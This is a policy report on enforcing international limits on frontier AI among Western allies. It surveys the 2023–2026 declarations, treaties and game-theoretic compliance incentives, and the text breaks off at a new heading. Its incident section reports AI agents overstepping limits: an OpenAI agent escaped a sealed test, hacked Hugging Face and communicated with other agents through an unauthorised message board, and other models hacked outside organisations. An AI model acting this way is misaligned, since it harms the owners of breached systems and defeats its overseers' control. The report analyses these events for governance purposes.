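# How Western allies could enforce international limits on frontier AI development

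## Frontier AI, the Western allies and the meaning of enforcement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the projects to build their successors. A few companies, most of them American, make these models. During 2026, a growing number of governments said that the technology must stay under human control. In September, leaders and ministers from about twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed a text that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release and possibly an international institution to verify that developers follow the rules. The text is not legally binding and includes no penalties.

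The Western allies are the G7 and EU countries, the other NATO members, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. If any group can turn the wish for limits on frontier AI into a rule, it is probably this one, because most of the leading companies and much of the chip supply are in these countries. But people often argue about whether a limit is desirable as if that settled whether it could be enforced.

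### How companies build a frontier model, and where

To build a model, a company buys or rents many thousands of AI chips, processors that do vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and links them in data centres. It then trains the model in two phases. In the first, software has the model predict each next fragment of a large part of the text on the internet, and adjusts billions of internal numbers (the weights) to improve its predictions. In the second, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the software strengthens whatever led to good scores. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, developers have to test for it afterwards.

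Engineers measure compute, the processing power used to develop frontier AI, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. Computing on that scale is hard to hide completely, and most proposals for limits rely on this.

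After testing a model, a company can release it either as a service on its own servers, which it can switch off, or by publishing the weights, which anyone can copy and nobody can recall. Companies also use many models internally before release, often as agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A rule that applies only from release does not cover this internal use.

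The United States hosts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. China hosts the strongest competitors, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Britain has the headquarters of Google DeepMind, which is American-owned, and France's Mistral trails the leaders. Europe hosts only 5% of global AI compute, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness*. The figures for talent are more hopeful. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count can include emigrants who have spent years in California, so it is a better guide to the researchers those countries might win back than to those they have now.

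The chips come from a longer chain of countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and Google designs its own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. It uses lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, with optics from Zeiss in Germany. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the specialised memory, and Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals and many of the other tools. So several allies without a frontier company still control something that every frontier company needs, although Taiwan, the most important link, is outside the group.

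In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which are national rules that require a licence to supply listed goods, software or services to foreigners, and Anthropic had to take its latest models offline. The company said it did not think the restrictions were warranted. President Emmanuel Macron of France called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger, but also called the move "strictly nationalist", as Capacity reported in *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. The suspension was brief, but the German Marshall Fund wrote in *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* that it confirmed European worries about dependence on American AI. A government can evidently stop a frontier company based in its country when it wants to, and its allies have little say.

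According to Uppsala University (2026), countries without their own frontier models can either adopt foreign systems and depend on whichever state controls them, or hold back and risk falling behind economically and militarily. Its researchers favour a third course, in which mid-sized economies pool compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. This would give the smaller allies more weight in any agreement, but it would also add another frontier developer for the agreement to restrain.

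### What "uncontrolled development" refers to

Uncontrolled development means building more capable AI without tested safeguards or outside oversight, so that people could lose control of it or misuse it on a large scale. For example, a group with modest skills could use a model to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Loss of control means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend and they cannot reliably notice or stop it.

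AI that speeds up AI research makes both dangers harder to manage, because it leaves less time to test, legislate or object. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human direction. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November 2026 that the world is approaching this "dangerous tipping point", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

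By late 2026 frontier models can work through long tasks on their own, write software, find and exploit previously unknown security holes, and do part of their makers' research. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI valued its research agents' work at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. Methods of control have not kept pace. Faisal quotes a letter to Burnham from the directors of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, who wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", the institute added (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026), and no reliable evidence shows that they will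 work on more powerful systems. The institute's statements are not a forecast of disaster, but they give reason to question building those systems.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Scientists had given such warnings for years, but governments were moved to act by a series of incidents in which AI agents accessed computer systems without authorization.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent had escaped from a closed environment during a security test and reached the internet, according to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee told Britain's AI minister in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that several agents had taken part and had communicated through an unauthorised message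 board. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test because the environment was supposed to be sealed.

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had hacked outside organisations. Meta reported a case in August. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a public portal for health statistics in June, and complained that the company had been slow to reveal it. At the end of September, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of a new one. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents across the industry.

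These cases are disputable evidence of loss of control. Industry critics blame security lapses by the companies, with some justification. Meta attributed its case to a "misconfiguration" in a test by an outside contractor, and Anthropic's testers had told the models to break into another machine as an exercise. The models did not start hacking unprompted. But if one wrong setting can give a model access to strangers' servers, containment depends on people getting every such setting right.

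How the cases came to light matters more for enforcement. Hugging Face noticed its intruder itself, but many of the other cases became known through the developers' own reviews and announcements. Google confirmed its case four months after the event, and only after a newspaper had asked.

### From a norm to enforcement

Politicians use words like commitment, treaty and enforcement loosely, so an example will help define them. Suppose five villages fish the same lake and its fish stock is shrinking.

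If most people around the lake think it wrong to fish in the spawning season, the villages have a norm, a shared expectation about behaviour, whether or not anyone has written it down. If the five mayors then sign a declaration that boats should stay ashore in spring, they have made a non-binding commitment, which is a signed promise that creates no legal duty and names no penalty. The September call on frontier AI is a promise of this kind. A treaty creates a legal duty, so a village that breaks it breaks the law, but the treaty may not specify what happens to that village next.

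Verification is how the parties to an agreement check on one another, and compliance means that they keep to its limits. Compliance is weaker evidence of an agreement's effect than it looks, since some parties could not have broken the limits anyway. A country with no large data centres, for example, complies with a limit on large training runs without effort.

Enforcement means consequences that outweigh the gains from a breach, together with the procedure for imposing them. Suppose the villages share an ice house, and any village that fishes in spring loses the use of it for the summer. If a spring catch is worth 100 coins and a village that cheats has an even chance of being caught, losing the ice must cost it more than 200 coins to deter it. A heavier penalty can partly make up for poor verification, but only if the other villages would impose it.

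The rule has to hold at three levels. Each village must keep its own fishermen ashore, the five must hold one another to the bargain, and together they must deal with a sixth village across the lake that never signed. In the case of AI:

- A government has to bind the companies on its territory. It has courts, fines and police for this, and the American action against Anthropic in June was an exercise of such power.
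- The allies have to bind one another. No court or police force stands over them by default, so if Washington were to let a company past an agreed limit, the others could respond only with what they had the nerve to withhold.
- The group has to influence outsiders, above all China, which have consented to nothing.

The tools get weaker from the first level to the last. Success at one level also does little to help at the others, so a strict law in Germany, for example, does not restrain a laboratory in San Francisco.

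At every level enforcement follows the same steps, in this order:

1. Define the limit. The parties need a line that an inspector can apply, whether they draw it by compute, by tested capability or by type of activity. Baker and colleagues warn that parties could verify a technical rule perfectly and still miss its purpose, if the rule does not track the danger.
2. Detect a breach. Someone has to find out, preferably someone other than the developer.
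3. Judge it. An accident, a misreading of the rule and a deliberate breach may look alike from outside, so the parties have to settle who decides and on what evidence. Baker and colleagues note that a party's refusal to cooperate with inspectors can itself count as a violation, and that nuclear non-proliferation works on a similar presumption.
4. Respond. The consequence has to follow, soon enough to matter and at a cost that the others are willing to bear.

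In the Hugging Face incident, enforcement failed at step one. The victim detected the intrusion within days, but no international rule defined a limit that OpenAI had crossed, and no body existed to judge the matter between states. The main restraint that followed, in September, was the company's own decision to pause. National laws on hacking and liability may still apply, and Dempsey describes a "whirlwind" of lawsuits and investigations.

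### The case for binding limits and the case against

Supporters argue first that no country can contain these risks alone. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, said this at a UN Security Council meeting in September, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Baker and colleagues add that even a well-meaning developer has reason to cut corners if its rivals do, and that leading companies have in some cases already fallen short of their voluntary safety promises. A binding rule would let careful developers stay careful without falling behind their rivals.

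Supporters of international limits disagree about how far to go. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, wants a treaty that forbids AI able to overpower humanity. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), asked governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, urge international legal efforts. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind want measures short of a ban, namely independent testing and a body led by the United States, though they disagree about Washington's role in it.

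It is harder to say who is opposed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the September call when Stanciuc (2026) wrote *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, but not signing is weak evidence of opposition. Burnham said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement. The reasons for rejecting binding limits are clearer than who holds them.

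One drawback of limiting frontier AI is that it delays the benefits. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, calls advanced AI an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress. Delay may also make AI less safe. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that OpenAI argued after the July breach that models with advanced hacking skills can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. These losses are a strong argument against a ban or a long pause, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to test a model before they release it.

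Another objection is that restraint would give up a lead to a rival. Lobbyists in Washington have argued that strict safety rules would hand America's advantage to China, and Baker and colleagues describe a Chinese debate in which the failure to develop AI counts as the greatest threat to security. Each side cites the other. This objection applies only to restraint that the rival does not match, so a mutual limit with good verification would answer it. It is uncertain whether verification can be that good. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

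Another objection is that enforcement could concentrate power. Inspectors with access to every large data centre would hold a great deal of sensitive information, and costly rules favour the companies that can already afford them. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim in July, told the Security Council that the biggest risk is the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and asked for more open-source AI. Supporters of enforcement cannot dismiss this concern, since Bengio also counts concentration of power among the major threats. It is probably the hardest objection to answer, because stronger enforcement tends to make the problem worse. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which helps prevent abuse by one state but does nothing for countries that have no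 say in the decision.

Finally, some doubt the risks themselves. Delangue warned that decisions should not be driven by science-fiction imagery or talk of AI as if it were a person. If the summer's incidents were security lapses, better security and existing law may be enough, and a treaty would lock in today's guesses for decades. The disagreement is over whether methods of control will improve as fast as the models do. Nobody can show that they will, though sceptics can fairly reply that nobody has shown they won't. Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, gave the supporters' answer in July when she warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*. Her argument holds even if a catastrophe is unlikely, as long as governments could not build an enforcement system quickly enough once the evidence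 was in.

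## What allied governments have agreed so far

Between November 2023 and December 2026, governments and AI companies agreed or endorsed nine main texts on the risks of AI that the Western allies helped shape. Eight are non-binding. The ninth, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, is a treaty, but its drafters focused on human rights and left out much of what happens inside a frontier laboratory. An ally that broke all nine would face very little beyond embarrassment.

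### Early promises, 2023 and 2024

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed, which is not true of any later text below. The signatories accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together. The declaration required no specific action, which probably explains why so many could sign.

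In the same year, the G7 governments, under Japan's presidency, wrote a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, as part of what they called the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 they added a reporting scheme, in which companies answer questions about how they follow the code and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round and 31 in the round published in October 2026, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the answers are the companies' own accounts of what they do.

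At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government called it a world first for companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe to do so together. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI among them. Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risks enough. Taken literally, the second promise is the strictest in the summit series, but each company decides for itself which risks are too great, so a company that goes ahead with a model has kept the promise by its own standard.

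### The one treaty

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025.

A country that has signed the convention must also ratify it, usually with its parliament's consent, before it is bound. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025 it still had too few ratifications to take effect. The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the current count.

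A government that ratifies the treaty must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs laws or other measures that provide for risk assessments, ensure people know when they are dealing with a machine, and let anyone whose rights an AI system has seriously affected complain and obtain a remedy. It must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. This is the duty closest to a limit on AI, but it doesn't require the government to impose either one.

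The exemptions cover a good deal of frontier development:

- National defence falls outside the convention altogether.
- A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, as long as they respect international law.
- Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
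- For private companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's own obligations and taking "other appropriate measures".

If the convention had been in force for the United States in July 2026, when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, the research exemption might well have applied because OpenAI was running a test. That would have depended on whether a break-in at a software host interferes with human rights, which lawyers could argue either way. Even if the exemption failed, the duty would have fallen on the American government, not OpenAI, and the government could have replied that its hacking laws were an appropriate measure.

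Monitoring is similarly light. Countries that have ratified meet in a Conference of the Parties. Each must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The conference can discuss a poor report and make recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or send inspectors. Parties are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. This may be enough for ordinary human-rights cases, because the injured person usually lives in the country at fault and can go to its courts. But a dangerous frontier model may threaten people on other continents, who have no such recourse.

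### Evian and the September call

On 17 June 2026, at a lunch during the G7 summit in Evian, France, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) bases this account on CNBC, whose two sources asked not to be named. Canada was in favour, but no government made a binding commitment.

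The leading companies will apparently accept some international rules, at least if Washington writes them. It is less clear what the smaller allies would gain. In the same month, Washington had forced Anthropic's latest models offline without consulting these allies, and a coalition with one leader could include the others in discussions without giving them a vote.

On 21 September a group of leaders published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, heads the list, followed by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. They made three demands:

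1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can obtain the expertise to evaluate models.
3. UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

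The word "mandatory" in the first demand is odd because the leaders addressed it to companies, and only a government can make a test mandatory. No signatory promised to pass a law. The third demand goes furthest because it touches on the first two steps of enforcement, a defined limit and a way to detect a breach, although the leaders named no threshold. They offered a meeting as the last step, the response to a breach.

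The list that Finland's president published on the first day has leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. Thirteen are Western allies: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye. The other seven are partners: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc counted 21 countries on the Dutch government's version a day later. Others can still endorse the text.

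The first list of signatories did not include the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Italy or South Korea, so none of the countries with the leading companies had signed. It did include the Netherlands and Germany, which supply the lithography machines and their optics. This gave the group some influence, but it had no direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Why Washington says no

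The American government had explained its position well before the call. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the US delegation to a summit in New Delhi in early 2026, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to the White House's text of his speech (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that rules built around speculative risks protect established companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He added that centralised control in the name of safety makes it more likely that the technology will be used for tyranny.

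President Donald Trump repeated the refusal at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the leaders published their call. He said the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

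Kratsios's worry about protecting established companies deserves a serious answer. Hugging Face's Clement Delangue, who is not an ally of the large laboratories, raised a similar concern at the same council meeting. But Kratsios also warned countries against joining efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", which comes close to ruling out every possible agreement, because any agreement that is more than symbolic imposes duties that limit a country's freedom of action. Earlier American governments accepted such limits when they thought they got enough in return, for instance when they let Russian inspectors visit American nuclear bases.

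Washington accepts some control of AI, but it objects to foreign or international bodies with authority over American companies, which an enforceable agreement would need in some form. Kratsios told the New Delhi audience that safeguards are necessary to earn the public's trust, as long as each country makes its own. The White House also negotiates when it likes the terms, as its narrow deal with China on AI incidents shows. In June it had gathered nearly three dozen countries behind its own declaration, which favours growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

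### The White House Accord

The American alternative came a week after the UN speech, on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with the president at the White House. Under the accord, each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and appoints staff with the power to keep the models from hacking into systems. Outside evaluators check these arrangements, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews the results.

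Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced any way to enforce it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who might sit on it.

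News of the first deadlines came on 3 December. The White House's AI task force expects the companies to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and the internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, described the deadlines as binding but wrote that any repercussions for missing them are unknown. Even so, failure to meet a dated requirement is easier to see than failure to meet a general pledge of "transparent safety protocols", because anyone can tell that a company without an outside evaluator on 1 January is late.

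The accord covers the most important companies, which the September call could not do, but it gives other governments no role. For example, the companies have not promised to tell the German or Australian government if an evaluator finds that a new model can attack power grids.

### From the digital ministers to Buckingham Palace

American officials still discuss these matters with their allies. The United States took part when the G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, together with the EU and the OECD. France, as host, issued a chair's statement, an unsigned summary of the meeting. It covers loss of control as well as misuse, and measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. As 春夏冬 explains, the G7 already handles AI security through four separate groups, for digital policy, cybersecurity, financial supervision and foreign affairs. The ministers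 considered a high-level group that would connect these four in an emergency, but did not decide to create it.

Macron wanted something firmer, and on 9 November he chaired a meeting from Paris with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. The resulting declaration is the most detailed of the 2026 texts. The governments and companies that signed it agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to have ways to shut the models down, "including during training and internal use". That phrase closes a gap in the September call, which proposed testing only before release.

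The drafters hedged other commitments. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and on incidents the signatories only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires nothing in a country without such standards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth.

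Official copies of the declaration differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that need immediate results. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds a fourth, "verification". Enforcement depends on verification, but a single word provides little basis for it.

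The lists of signatories differ too. Canada's list includes six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day Government.nl published a list of nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Canada's list also includes ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. One of the ten, Japan's Sakana AI, is missing from the Dutch list. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Germany, Australia and the European Commission, all of which backed the September call, are on neither list.

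The most recent text is a set of ten principles published on 4 December by the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions of international affairs. The principles grew out of a September meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, to which Charles III invited AI executives. Most are hard to disagree with, such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". Some of the notes beneath them are more concrete, such as the note that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI helps make the gravest decisions about their health or education, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026).

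It is unclear whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names them only as participants' employers. It also states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

### The agreements side by side

| Text or meeting | Who signed | Notable absences | What it involves | Binding in law? | If a signatory breaks it |
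|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Few | Joint study of the risks | No | Nothing |
| Hiroshima Process, from 2023 | G7 governments; 31 organisations reported in October 2026 | Any developer that prefers not to report | Voluntary reports on a code of conduct | No | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Published safety frameworks; no model with risks the company considers too great | No | Nothing |
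| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | US, UK, EU, Canada, Japan and others | China | Risk assessment, remedies and oversight to protect human rights | Only for states that ratify, once five have | Discussion among the parties; negotiation |
| G7 lunch at Evian, June 2026 | Nobody | – | Proposals for a US-led coalition and a testing forum | No | – |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the president of the European Commission (first list) | US, UK, France, Japan, Italy, South Korea, China | Testing before release, shared incident reports, a possible UN institution | No | Nothing |
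| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six American companies | All other governments; Microsoft | Internal controls, outside evaluators, board committees | No | Nothing announced |
| G7 chair's statement, 20 October 2026 | Nobody; France issued it as chair | – | Closer coordination; a high-level group as an option | No | – |
| Paris declaration, 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies (list of 10 November) | US, Germany, European Commission, China; Google, Meta | Common evaluation framework, shutdown mechanisms, whistleblower channels | No | Nothing |
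| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | No governments; companies helped to write them | – | Ten general principles | No | Nothing |

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are the only governments on both the September and November lists. The only 2026 text in the table that the American government signed is the one Trump signed with American companies. So no 2026 text in the table has the signatures of all five of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, even though none carries a penalty.

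### The testing institutes

The allies have cooperated more steadily on technical work. After the Bletchley summit, Britain, the United States, Japan and others set up public institutes to test frontier models, and in 2024 they linked these in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Dropping the word "safety" may have made it easier for the United States to stay.

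The network's main job is to make test results comparable, which is difficult because results can depend on how many attempts a test allows. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain hacking task once in every five attempts. An institute that lets it try once has a 20% chance of seeing it succeed, while one that allows ten independent attempts has a chance of about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Two competent teams could therefore report opposite results for the same model. The institutes run joint exercises on the same models to find such differences and agree on methods. Without this work, an international limit based on tested capability would be unworkable, since every disputed result would turn into an argument about how to test.

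The network has no power over companies. Institutes like the British and American ones have tested models mainly by agreement with the developers, who decide which models to share, how early, and with how much access to their inner workings. If testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and their own government, but they cannot stop a release. Institutes in other member countries cannot demand the model to check the findings themselves. The EU is a partial exception because its AI Act gives officials legal powers over some developers.

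Governments nevertheless keep assigning the network more work. The Paris signatories and the G7 ministers both named it as a body to build on, but neither gave it a right to inspect anything. If a company stopped cooperating with the testers, the network could not compel it to resume.

### Do non-binding texts lead to binding ones?

Voluntary agreements have sometimes become binding treaties, but not always. In 1989 two UN agencies began a voluntary procedure under which a country could refuse imports of certain dangerous chemicals and pesticides. Governments and exporters got used to it, and in 1998 governments turned it into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, which took effect in 2004. At the Rio summit in 1992, some governments wanted a forest treaty, but several countries with large tropical forests objected, and governments settled for a non-binding statement of principles. There is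 still no global forest treaty more than thirty years later.

The chemicals procedure began as a specific practice that officials could follow for years before it became compulsory. The forest principles included no such practice, and the countries with most of the forests did not want a treaty. The AI texts are becoming more specific. Reports under the Hiroshima code, shutdown mechanisms during training and an evaluator in place by a set date are all provisions that a legislature could copy into law. But frontier AI is more like forests in that the United States has most of the leading companies and rejects outside control of them.

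Optimists can point to how quickly the subject has grown. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the UN's general debate in September mentioned AI, compared with five statements four years earlier. Britain and Japan were absent from the September call but were on the Paris list seven weeks later. Some signatories of the White House Accord say they want more. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both described it as only "a start".

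Promises may also be taking the place of rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated the accord as if the job were done. Duball presents it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes. A signed agreement puts politicians under less pressure to pass a law, so companies that expect a law have good reason to offer an agreement first. However, the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so its signatories have left that possibility open.

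The texts seem to be a step towards rules for the allies that already want them, but a substitute for rules in the United States, at least under this administration. Those allies can do only a limited amount alone, because most of the companies are in the United States. More declarations are unlikely to change that unless they give Washington something it wants. Burnham plans to seek international guardrails during Britain's presidency of the G20, but has warned that waiting for its summit in November 2027 would be too slow. The accord's first deadline, on 31 December, will be an earlier test. If a company misses it and the White House does nothing, that would suggest the accord's "morally binding" commitments have little force.

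## Why governments break rules they support

A government can want a limit on frontier AI, sign it in good faith and still have reason to break it later. Its restraint is valuable if other governments also keep to the limit, but may do more harm than good if they don't. Some breaches are hypocritical, but an agreement that relied on sincerity could fail even if every government that signed it were sincere.

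### Two allies and two games

Canada and France each have an AI company that wants to catch up with the American leaders. If the two governments agree on a limit, each can then enforce it on its company (restrain) or quietly let the company exceed it (race). Both governments would rather both restrain than both race. The table gives the value of each outcome to each government on an arbitrary scale, with Canada's number first.

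| Canada | France | No shared danger | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Restrains | Races | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Races | Restrains | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without a shared danger, racing is better for Canada whatever France does. Canada gets 4 instead of 3 if France restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if France races. France is in the same position, so both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 by both restraining themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because Canada would still do better by racing even if it were certain that France would restrain itself. The two governments need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty.

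Suppose that if either company races, there is a 10% chance of an accident in which each country loses 20 points. That takes an average of 2 points off every outcome except joint restraint. Canada now does best by matching France, which makes this a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. If Canada thinks France will show restraint with probability p, it expects 3p − 2(1 − p) from restraint and 2p − (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better when p is above one half. If Canada lost 5 points instead of 2 when it alone showed restraint, it would have to be more than 80% sure that France would show restraint too.

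So the dispute over AI's dangers is also a dispute over which game the governments are in. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of an accident passes 5%. If France puts the chance at 2% and Canada puts it at 10%, France will race, and Canada, expecting this, will race too. The model is crude because it assumes that two reckless companies are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer doubled the danger, Canada would do better to hold back even if France raced.

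Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies the same reasoning to the two largest AI powers. Each would be foolish to hold back unless it was confident enough that the other was holding back too. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that both sides prefer to comply. She does not expect them to trust each other or to verify compliance perfectly.

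### How large a penalty has to be

Like the fishing villages, governments comply with a limit when the penalty for cheating, multiplied by the chance of being caught and punished, exceeds the gain. Suppose a government would gain $10 billion by letting its company go past the limit. Its partners have a 50% chance of catching it, and they would then cut off its chip supplies, which would cost it $30 billion. The expected penalty is $15 billion, so the government complies.

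Delay reduces that figure. If the partners take three years to act and the government discounts future losses by 10% a year, the $30 billion loss is worth about $22.5 billion today, and the expected penalty falls to $11.3 billion. A minister who expects to be out of office by then may discount it much more. With AI, the gain may also grow in the meantime, because a model built in breach of the limit can help build its successor.

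If the partners accept the evidence in only three cases out of four, the expected penalty falls to about $8.5 billion and cheating becomes profitable. An accused government can usually raise some doubt, for instance by blaming the breach on an accident or a wrong setting in a test.

The partners must also be willing to punish a government that cheats. If they would lose $6 billion in chip sales by doing so, and value the deterrent effect on others at $5 billion, they will not act. A government that knows this can treat the chance of punishment as zero, however good the inspectors are. A longer cut-off that raised the penalty to $36 billion would in theory make compliance worthwhile, but the partners would also lose more sales. Each partner would also rather leave the punishment to the others, so the partners face a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

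### What the company leaders offered in September 2026

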